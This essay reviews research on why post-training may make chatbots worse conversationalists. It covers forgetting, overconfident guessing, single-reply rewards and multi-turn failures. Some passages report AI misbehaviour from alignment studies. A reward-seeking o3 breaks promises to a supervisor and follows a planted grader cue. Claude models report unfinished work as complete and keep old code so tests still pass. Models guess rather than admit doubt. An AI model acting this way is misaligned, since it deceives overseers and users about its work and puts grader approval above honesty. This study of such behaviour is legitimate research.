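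A model that practises little except tasks such as coding may lose conversational skills it once had, or it may keep them but treat every message as a task out of habit. One way to find out which has happened is to tell the model that there is nothing to solve and the user just wants to talk. If the conversation improves at once, the model still had the skills.

If a model has forgotten how to converse, it should also be worse at many other skills it didn't practise in training, such as translation and telling jokes. A habit picked up from training tasks should instead make its replies resemble those tasks, with headings, a conclusion and a list of next steps.

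### Does a model forget what it stops practising?

The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model gives conversation little protection, because it averages the drift over the prompts used in training. If a share *m* of those prompts are tasks and the rest are conversation, the penalty is

$$\beta\,\big[\,m\,D_{\text{task}} + (1-m)\,D_{\text{chat}}\,\big]$$

where each *D* is the average drift on that kind of prompt. If 95% of the prompts are tasks, a given amount of drift in conversation costs only one-nineteenth as much as the same drift on tasks. If all of them are tasks, the model's conversation can change without any penalty.

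Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, make the same criticism of the penalty. They found that open reasoning models had got worse at core skills such as perception and faithfulness. Their remedy mixes general material back into the training and keeps shifting weight from goals on which the model has stopped improving to those on which it is doing badly or erratically. In tests on two small models that handle both images and text, this preserved general skills and improved reasoning. Forgetting therefore seems to be a risk of RLVR, but one that developers can reduce without giving up the gains. It is less clear whether the same holds for conversation, which is a different skill from perception and faithfulness.

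Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran a more controlled test. They trained three copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The other two learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, one with the larger model's long reasoning included and one without it.

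| Test | Base model | Imitation, with reasoning | Imitation, without reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| CoQA (questions in a running conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

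Reinforcement learning improved the model's mathematics most and did no harm on the other four tests, while imitation did a great deal. Among more than 20 released reasoning models, those trained by reinforcement learning also consistently kept more of their other abilities.

Huan and colleagues summarise the effect in a transferability index. For each test they take the change in score as a fraction of the base model's score, average these fractions within each group of tests, and then calculate

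$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average gain outside reasoning}}{\text{average gain in mathematics}}$$

The index was +29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for imitation with reasoning. Most of the +29 comes from CoQA, where the score nearly tripled from a very low start. Without CoQA, the index would be about +5, so the experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning did no damage but only weak evidence that it helped.

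The collapse under imitation may not be forgetting either. HaluEval usually asks for a yes or a no, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2% suggests that the model rarely gave an answer the scoring program could read, perhaps because it wrote out a solution instead of giving one word. If so, the model may still have had the skill being tested. The base model also scored below 50%, so some of the gain from reinforcement learning may likewise come from giving answers the program could read.

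Reinforcement learning also changed the model's choice of words less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, it mostly shifted logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation shifted many words unrelated to the problem. This agrees with the results for Olmo 3, where the version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept almost all of its variety.

These findings count against the idea that rewards for correct answers destroy a model's other skills. They don't show that reasoning models in general keep those skills, because developers often train a model to imitate worked solutions before any reinforcement learning begins. If such a model seems stiff, the cause might be this imitation of mathematical solutions rather than the reward. CoQA is also only a loose test of conversation, because it checks whether a model can answer follow-up questions correctly,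 and a model could do that and still be very dull to talk to.

### Guessing instead of admitting doubt

One side effect of task rewards follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right is then worth *p* on average, and "I don't know" is worth zero, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, guessing pays only when

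$$p - k(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

When *k* is 1, the model should guess only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. An all-or-nothing reward sets *k* to 0.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call side effects like this the "RLVR tax". They compared ordinary assistants with reasoning models on factual questions and counted how many questions each left unanswered. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is always 90% confident and right 30% of the time has an error of 0.6. They calculated accuracy and calibration error only on the questions that all the models in a family attempted.

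| Model | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary assistant | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, imitated a reasoning model | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary assistant | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The Qwen reasoning models answered almost every question and were no more accurate than the assistant that had often declined to answer. In conversation, this would sound like someone who rarely admits to not knowing something. If someone asked which of two flats to rent, the model would pick one, whereas a friend might first ask how far each is from work.

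But imitation alone, with no reward for correct answers, produced nearly the whole drop in unanswered questions. DeepSeek-R1 became more accurate and better calibrated, although it gained only modest accuracy on the questions it newly attempted. Tu and colleagues therefore describe the tax as neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR. They also counted a question as unanswered whenever they could not extract an answer from the reply, so some of the drop may come from better formatting rather than from more attempts to answer.

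The evidence on following instructions is mixed too. Tu and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on long reasoning became worse at keeping to a requested format, but also one in which RLVR made models better at following precise instructions.

They also review research on whether RLVR teaches new abilities at all. When researchers give the base model as many attempts at each problem as the trained one, much of the difference between them often disappears. This suggests that RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, although longer training has sometimes produced solutions that the base model did not find in repeated attempts. If that is RLVR's main effect, a model that has become worse to talk to is more likely to be using its conversational abilities less often than to have lost them.

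### Can a narrow reward change behaviour elsewhere?

Habit can be the answer only if something models learn on tasks spreads to situations that aren't tasks. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, found an example in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A player can therefore earn 5 points a round instead of 3 by defecting against a partner who keeps cooperating.

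Jiao and colleagues rewarded a model for the points it scored against a cooperative partner, and it learned to defect. It also became more selfish in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how much of a sum to give another. It became more individualistic on a standard measure of how people weigh their own gains against others', and its answers to a narcissism questionnaire shifted the same way.

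So rewarding the model with a few points in one game changed how it behaved outside that game. However, this game rewarded selfishness directly, whereas mathematics problems don't reward any attitude towards other people. Dividing money with a stranger is also much more like the Prisoner's Dilemma than chatting about a novel is like algebra.

The o3 experiment by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI concerns ordinary training on tasks. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes the grader will reward. These usually coincide, so the researchers used invented documents in which they differed. They took versions of o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on the documents, which were written to look like academic papers, news articles and textbooks. In one set, graders rewarded finishing the task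 at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped what the graders rewarded and what the leadership wanted.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, in a task that it couldn't complete without that tool. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards completion}) - P(\text{breaks promise} \mid \text{grader rewards honesty})$$

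A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap. For an early version of o3, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. For a late version, they were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. The researchers also tested programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The model also sided with the grader more on these as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

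The run contained no safety training, so task rewards alone can produce this attention to the grader. The size of the effect is less certain. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The trend towards the grader was also stronger on some tests than on others.

The authors illustrate the attitude with a late version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text beside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The authors admit they picked their most striking transcripts.

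A chatbot this strongly driven to score well might well be tiresome to talk to, because it would cover every point a grader could look for, whether or not the user wanted them. The translated thoughts of Claude Mythos 5.1 during an emotional conversation, which mentioned maximising a score, are consistent with this. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the o3 experiment, warns that the habit may depend on the setting. A model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training, but in ordinary chat follow rough rules about what satisfies users.

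### Work that only looks finished

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 long, difficult tasks. The models often did part of a task and reported that they had finished. In their reports, they listed everything they had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down what was missing.

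In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that it could handle interruptions. The model added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It called this an "additive approach". When he asked directly whether it had carried out the change, it said it hadn't.

He calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that faulty rewards caused it. A model might get a higher reward if it skips a part where it could visibly fail and doesn't mention the omission. He also finds that models "barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks where a program can't check the result. A program can't check conversation either. A reply with a confident summary and a tidy list can look attentive but miss what the user meant.

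Greenblatt's explanation doesn't quite match the suspicion about code and mathematics, though, because he mainly blames how companies grade work that is hard to check. Check marks in a response may impress a person or a language model acting as judge, but they can't make broken code pass a good test. If he is right, a company that replaced mathematics problems with badly graded conversations could make its chatbot worse.

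Greenblatt's evidence comes from his own use of the models and what colleagues told him. He often leaves them to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and he expects people who work closely with a model on typical programming to see fewer of these faults. He also thinks the lack of effort on writing has partly separate causes. In April he gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be much rarer within a year. He was more pessimistic about work on which experts disagree, and people disagree about what makes good conversation.

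### Did OpenAI damage its models' writing or neglect it?

Altman has come close to conceding a trade-off between technical skill and writing. In Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, he attributes GPT-5.2's poor prose to OpenAI's limited bandwidth and says that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". According to the article, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.2 heavily for coding and spreadsheets and hardly mentioned writing.

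Altman described neglect of writing rather than damage from training on code. If OpenAI merely spent its time elsewhere, it can fix the prose by working on it, whereas damage from training on code would make that work harder. Altman seemed to expect a fix, since he told the town hall that later GPT-5 models would "hopefully" write much better than GPT-4.5, as Search Engine Journal reports.

Companies repeat much of post-training for each new model, so a skill can decline because they neglect it. OpenAI could have worked carefully on writing for GPT-4.5 and done little for GPT-5.2, and users would notice the loss even if training on code had done no harm.

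OpenAI gave a different explanation for the protests of August 2025. Its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) listed writing among the new model's strengths, alongside coding and mathematics. At a dinner with reporters about a week later, Altman said OpenAI had "screwed some things up in the rollout", according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. The company had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome a better model and hadn't considered how attached some people were to GPT-4o. Platformer's reporter thought GPT-5 was clearly better than its predecessors at creative writing as well as coding. Altman's admission about writing therefore covers only one later model, not the warmth that the #keep4o users missed.

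### Reasoning trained for conversation

If learning to reason made models worse at talking, teaching them to reason about conversation should not help. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained small models to think at length before replying to everyday requests, such as planning meals or outlining an essay. A reward model fitted to human preferences scored each reply, instead of a program that checks the answer. For comparison, they gave other copies the same training without the thinking.

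The models first imitated replies written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and then went through reinforcement learning on about 7,500 requests from real chats. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, and the others from 0 to 100.

| Model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as released | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 55.0 |
| With chat training, no thinking | 42.0 | 45.6 | 19.9 | 83.6 |
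| With chat training and thinking | 50.4 | 58.7 | 22.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as released | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 |
| With chat training, no thinking | 37.4 | 41.6 | 16.3 | 72.6 |
| With chat training and thinking | 46.3 | 50.5 | 20.8 | 75.6 |

Having the model think before it answers raised every score in the table, though mostly by less than the chat training did. But in a version that started from the Llama base model, thinking lowered the creative writing score from 84.2 to 80.9. Thinking therefore often improves a model's chat, and it isn't what makes models bad at it.

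The same paper also contains some of the better evidence that training on mathematics makes models worse at conversation. Open models that had learned to think on mathematics problems did worse on WildBench than ordinary assistants. They trailed Bhaskar and colleagues' models by 10 to 25 points on chat and creative writing, and a large gap remained after further reinforcement learning. Training on mathematics may leave a habit that is hard to remove. Alternatively, the mathematics models may have started at a disadvantage, since the chat models had already learned to imitate Gemini's replies to varied requests.

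High scores on these tests also don't guarantee that people will enjoy talking to a model. The trained Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on WildBench by 50.4 to 46.2, but the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o would probably disagree with that ranking. Automated judges produced the chat scores. The reward model scored one reply at a time, so the training did not directly reward replies that improved the next exchange.

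Still, the experiment suggests that neglect of chat may take little training to correct. Even when Bhaskar and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and trained the Llama base model directly on about 7,000 chat requests, it beat Meta's own assistant on the chat tests, with an average score of 15.6 to 10.1. Meta's assistant had gone through several stages of training with more than 25 million examples.

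### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies gradually increases the share of task training and measures the effect on conversation. Bhaskar and colleagues come closest. They found that the choice of prompts mattered a great deal, and they preferred real chat requests to a broader collection with a high proportion of mathematics. But comparing collections doesn't show how conversation changes as a company adds more tasks.

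A good test would train two sets of models from the same starting point. In the first set, the total amount of training would stay fixed while code, mathematics and agent tasks replaced more and more of the chat training. In the second, every model would get the same chat training, and some would also train on tasks. If conversation got worse only in the first set, the cause would be neglect of chat training, as Altman suggested. If it also got worse in the second, the task training itself would be harming conversation. People would talk to the models for weeks without knowing which was which. In some conversations, the model would be told just to chat, to see whether that restored its earlier manner.

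## Why do rewards for single replies produce poor dialogue?

A company could train a model entirely on real chats and still make it worse at conversation by scoring each reply separately. People who rank replies for RLHF usually see the conversation so far, but not what happens next. A reply that looks unhelpful to them may make a good next reply possible.

Suppose someone writes, "Can you write something for Sam's leaving do?" Of the people who send this request, 60% want a speech and 40% want a message for a card. A model that guesses and writes a speech satisfies 60% of them, so its average score is 0.6. The model could instead ask which one the person wants. A rater who sees only that question might give it 0.3, because it contains neither a speech nor a message. But once the person answers, the model writes what they want 95% of the time, so asking leads to an average score of 0.95.

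When the reward covers only a single reply, guessing scores 0.6 and asking a question scores 0.3, so the model learns to guess. If the reward is instead measured one turn later, asking scores 0.95 while guessing still scores 0.6, and the model learns to ask. For a model that starts out guessing half the time and asking half the time, with β at 0.25, the exponential formula for the result of training gives 77% guesses under the first reward and 80% questions under the second.

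These numbers are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact odds. When a request has two readings, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5, so a reward that gives every question 0.3 never favours asking. The delayed reward favours asking unless the more likely reading has a probability above 0.95, so it also discourages needless questions.

### How often do chatbots check what people mean?

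Common ground is linguists' term for the knowledge that two speakers share and know they share. Speakers build it with grounding acts. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) studies three of them: clarifying questions, which check what the other person meant; follow-up questions, which ask for more; and acknowledgements such as "I see", which signal understanding.

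"Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations" compared GPT-3.5 with people in 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person comforted another, taught English or asked for a donation to charity. For each message from the helper, teacher or fundraiser, GPT-3.5 received the conversation up to that point and wrote its own next message. GPT-4 then labelled grounding acts, such as follow-up questions and acknowledgements, in both sets of messages. On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the people's to contain one.

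| Share of messages | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: follow-up questions | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Emotional support: acknowledgements | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Emotional support: clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0% |
| English teaching: follow-up questions | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| English teaching: acknowledgements | 16.6% | 5.7% |
| English teaching: clarifying questions | 3.8% | 0.6% |

The acknowledgement figures exaggerate the difference because the researchers counted only messages that did nothing but acknowledge. If a model wrote "I understand" and then gave advice, the message wasn't counted. The lack of questions is a more serious fault, especially in emotional support, where a helper who doesn't ask may give advice about the wrong problem.

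To look for a cause, the researchers trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, first by imitation and then with DPO, a form of preference training. They measured how often the model used a grounding act at the same points as a person, after allowing for chance. This agreement showed no clear change after imitation, but fell for all three acts as preference training went on. The raw rates were more mixed, with follow-up questions dropping from 20% of messages to 16%, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19% and clarifying questions from 0.5% to 0.9%. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human preferences, both the rates and the agreement fell on average.

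The preference data used for Mistral was biased against asking questions. Of the preferred replies, 13.8% included a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Only about 12% of the examples for the imitation stage included one, so rewards aren't the only reason a model might rarely ask questions.

A prompt can make a model ask questions again, but it doesn't make the model time them well. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, follow-up questions rose to 42% of its messages, compared with 28% for human supporters. But it still didn't ask clarifying questions at the points where people did.

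### What happens in real chats?

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of people using ChatGPT-style assistants and Microsoft's Bing Chat instead of simulated replies. The assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their messages, compared with 6% for users. Users also made nearly 16 times as many follow-up requests as the assistants did.

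These ratios exaggerate the problem because they compare assistants with users, who have a different role. In a third collection, where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of messages. Users naturally make more requests, although they made only 1.7 times as many follow-ups as the human assistant did.

Chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to a chatbot, compared with 3% of their messages to a person. The collections contain different kinds of tasks, which may account for some of these differences.

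Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of opening messages corrected or restated something. After one such message, the next did the same 30% of the time. A bad guess may cause later misunderstandings, or some requests may be hard to explain.

Shaikh and colleagues turned these logs into a test called RIFTS, with 1,740 opening requests. The right response to each is a clarifying question, a follow-up question or a direct answer. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 23% of the time on average, below the 33% expected from choosing at random. They were right 96% of the time when they only had to answer, and 2% of the time when they should have asked a question.

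The test's criteria for when a model should ask are debatable. "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, though many people would be happy with a short list of causes. The labels also depend on a model that predicted users' next moves only modestly better than chance, though the researchers kept just its most confident correct predictions. Still, a small Llama model's score rose to 54% when it received instructions from that predictor on whether to ask. The Llama model could ask useful kinds of question but rarely did so without instructions.

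### Judging a question by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested the remedy in the leaving-do example. They used short factual questions to which people had given different answers, often because they had read the question differently. For each question they simulated several users, each expecting one of those answers. Every simulated user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then gave a final answer. The score for the clarifying question *q* was the share of the *k* users who got the answer they expected:

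$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = y_i\big]$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the answer that user *i* expected and *ŷ*ᵢ is the one the model gave. A direct answer's score was the share of users it satisfied immediately. If a direct answer and a question had the same score, the direct answer was preferred, so that the model would not learn to ask unnecessary questions.

The next table gives F1 scores, which reward a model for finding the expected answers and penalise wrong ones.

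| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks first, trained by imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks first, questions scored by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks first, questions scored by the next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The ordinary reward model was trained on 3.8 million judgements of single replies. Compared with imitation alone, its rewards improved Llama 2 but made little difference to the other two models, while scoring questions by their results improved all three by five to seven points.

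Some of that gain probably comes from the simulated users. Asking clarifying questions also helped when there was only one correct answer, raising Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3. The simulated user had the answer, so its replies could narrow the possibilities even though the researchers removed any that stated the answer. A real person who asks a factual question usually can't give such hints.

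Teaching a model when to ask for clarification was harder. One version of Llama 2 could either ask or answer, but it agreed with people about which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% from choosing at random. In conversation, that model would often ask someone to explain a clear remark.

### Better first replies and worse second replies

A small experiment in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows how training on single exchanges can make the next exchange worse. The researchers built chat models with an adjustable setting, λ, for the strength of preference training. At 0 the model has only imitation training, at 1 it has the full effect of preference training, and higher values exaggerate that effect. Another language model scored the first and second replies in test conversations out of 10. The table gives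 the scores for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, first with the usual imitation training and then with an extra pass through a set of longer conversations.

| λ | First reply | Second reply | First reply, extra practice | Second reply, extra practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.43 | 7.01 | 7.60 | 7.20 |
| 0.5 | 8.17 | 7.53 | 8.14 | 7.48 |
| 1.0 | 8.21 | 6.70 | 8.56 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 8.48 | 5.94 | 8.48 | 7.21 |
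| 2.0 | 8.51 | 5.58 | 8.51 | 7.06 |

In one test, the model solved a puzzle about five executives' parking spaces. The user then asked for the car colours in order from last to first. The model listed popular car colours through history, starting with black, white and silver, instead of the colours of the cars in the puzzle. This reply would have been relevant if the request had stood alone, but it was useless as a follow-up to the puzzle.

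Zhu and colleagues call this an alignment tax, but they blame the preference data, which consisted entirely of single exchanges, rather than the values that the training taught. Extra training on longer conversations removed most of the damage, which supports their explanation.

Training on single exchanges doesn't always make second replies worse, however. The large drop occurred when the researchers trained only one added layer of the network. When they trained the whole Qwen model on the same data, its second-reply score rose from 7.01 to 7.80, and the Llama models' second-reply scores didn't fall below their starting values at any setting. The large drop therefore required an unusual training method as well as narrow data.

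### When information arrives in pieces

People often explain what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) imitated this by splitting 600 complete requests into pieces and having a simulated user give at most one piece per message. One request was a school problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes and needs 60. The simulated user first asked how long Jay would take to be ready for the snowball fight, and gave the numbers later.

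Across 15 models and six kinds of task, including code, mathematics and summaries, scores fell by an average of 39% when the models received the pieces of a task separately. When they received the same pieces together as a bulleted list, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

The researchers ran every conversation ten times to see whether the models had become less capable or less reliable. Scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably.

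The models tended to offer a complete solution before they had all the information, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then relied on that solution even after later messages contradicted it. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others, and their replies were longer, which left room for more assumptions. Repeating all the information at the end raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it scored when it got the full request at the start.

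A reward for single replies would encourage models to offer a complete solution before they have all the information, because it looks better than a partial one to someone judging the first reply. But Laban and Hayashi didn't train any models, so they can't show that rewards caused this habit. The models also had no warning that more information was coming, which may be another reason they answered early.

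Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test and found a loss of 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues ran the same comparison on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the size of the loss depended on both the model and the task. Models that did better with complete requests did not reliably do better when requests came in pieces.

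Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies make its later answers worse. They replayed 2,973 finished conversations with the same user messages, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged." The final answers improved by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. In a smaller set, they repeated the word to match the original reply's length and the improvement was about the same, so shorter conversations don't explain the improvement.

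The model's own replies therefore do some harm. The average effect is small, but some replies do much more damage than others. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, replacing one of the model's replies improved the result in 64% of cases. But the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of these improvements could be luck.

Scores also fell in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used conversations that began with real patients' questions. GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's dropped from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that splits the same task across several messages.

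### Training a model to look ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed the reward so that it covers the rest of the conversation. For each possible reply, their system simulates several ways the conversation could continue and averages the scores:

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *m* is the reply, *f* is a simulated continuation and *g* is what the user wants to achieve. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user, and is given the goal but doesn't state it fully at the start. To save computing power, the simulation runs only a few turns ahead.

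The score for a whole conversation has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

The first part measures success, for example by comparing the finished document with the one the user had in mind. The second takes off points for every token the user has to read or write. The third is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the conversation was.

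They trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward and compared it with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions.

| Result in simulated conversations | Original | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to the goal (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code passing its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
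| Tokens per mathematics conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Interactivity when writing documents, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The task gains were modest. In mathematics, for instance, the gain over the prompted model was eight more correct answers out of 200. Interactivity rose most, which is the least surprising result because the reward included a judge's rating of almost the same trait. The prompted model sometimes asked unnecessary questions, as GPT-3.5 had done.

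To isolate the effect of looking ahead, the researchers also trained a copy of the model on the document task with the same measures of success, efficiency and interactivity, but applied them only to the current reply. That copy did worse than the ones trained on simulated continuations. This supports the claim that how far into the conversation the reward extends matters, as well as what it measures.

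The researchers then asked 201 people recruited online to write documents with an unnamed assistant. Those given CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those given an assistant without this training. Participants commented that the ordinary assistants passively agreed with them, while CollabLLM asked useful questions and made suggestions.

This is good evidence that single-reply rewards leave room for improvement, at least for a small model and a writing task. It is weaker evidence of how good a chatbot is as company in a long, casual chat, because every participant had a document to finish.

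### Can a language model stand in for a user?

Most of these experiments use language models to simulate users, and the models may be poor substitutes for people. A simulated user supplies every missing fact, while a person may lose interest, change their mind or not know what they want.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take this objection seriously. The researchers collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw letter strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was a real English word. The researchers gave a model the transcript up to each response and measured the probability it gave to the person's actual response.

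Base models predicted people better than the assistants made from them did in almost every comparison. The differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but they have grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-trained models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

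Binz and colleagues found that the assistants' most likely answers had become less accurate predictions. The assistants' answers also vary less than people's, as happens with stories and metaphors, but this doesn't fully explain why they do worse. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference.

They describe the loss as a form of alignment tax, but they measured all of post-training, so the loss can't be attributed specifically to safety training. The result also doesn't show that assistants are poor conversation partners, since a model can be pleasant to talk to without predicting which key someone will press. It matters here mainly because both CollabLLM and the test with split-up requests used an assistant, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate the user.

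The loss is also avoidable. Further training on human responses made a model 0.28 standard deviations better at predicting people in experiments that weren't in its training data. Developers could therefore train simulated users on what people do, instead of asking an assistant to play the user.

For now, the best reply to the objection is evidence from real people, and CollabLLM's gains carried over to its 201 users. In the experiment with split-up requests, the researchers read several hundred conversations and found simulation errors that disadvantaged the assistant in fewer than 2%. Laban suspects that real conversations would go even worse because people change their minds, but they might go better, since a person who notices a bad assumption can point it out immediately.

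### Would longer-term rewards keep people talking?

A reward that covers a whole conversation might also teach a model to make conversations longer. Suppose a company gives 0.6 points for every turn the user enjoys. A model that settles a request in one turn earns 0.6 points, while one that spreads it over five turns with pleasant questions earns 3. Counting rewards further into the future strengthens this incentive, because the model gets credit for all the turns it adds.

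CollabLLM avoids this by rewarding the result once and penalizing length. Its conversations became shorter as well as more interactive. But the formula caps the penalty at 1. If λ, the penalty per token, were 0.0005, a conversation would reach the cap after 2,000 tokens, and further tokens would add no penalty. A penalty that works for writing a document could therefore fail to discourage a companion chatbot from prolonging a conversation for hours.

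A chatbot that asks more questions may also put privacy at risk, because people may reveal things about themselves that they would not have volunteered. Shaikh and colleagues raise this concern about their own proposals, and add that skill at building common ground could help a chatbot manipulate people.

This kind of reward is also hard to apply to ordinary conversation, which has no finished product to check. A user who mentions that she has finished a long novel isn't trying to produce anything, so the part of CollabLLM's score that measures success doesn't apply. The rest of the score is only a penalty for length and a judge's opinion of how engaging the chat was. A developer would need some other sign that the conversation was worthwhile, such as whether the user is still glad of it a week later.
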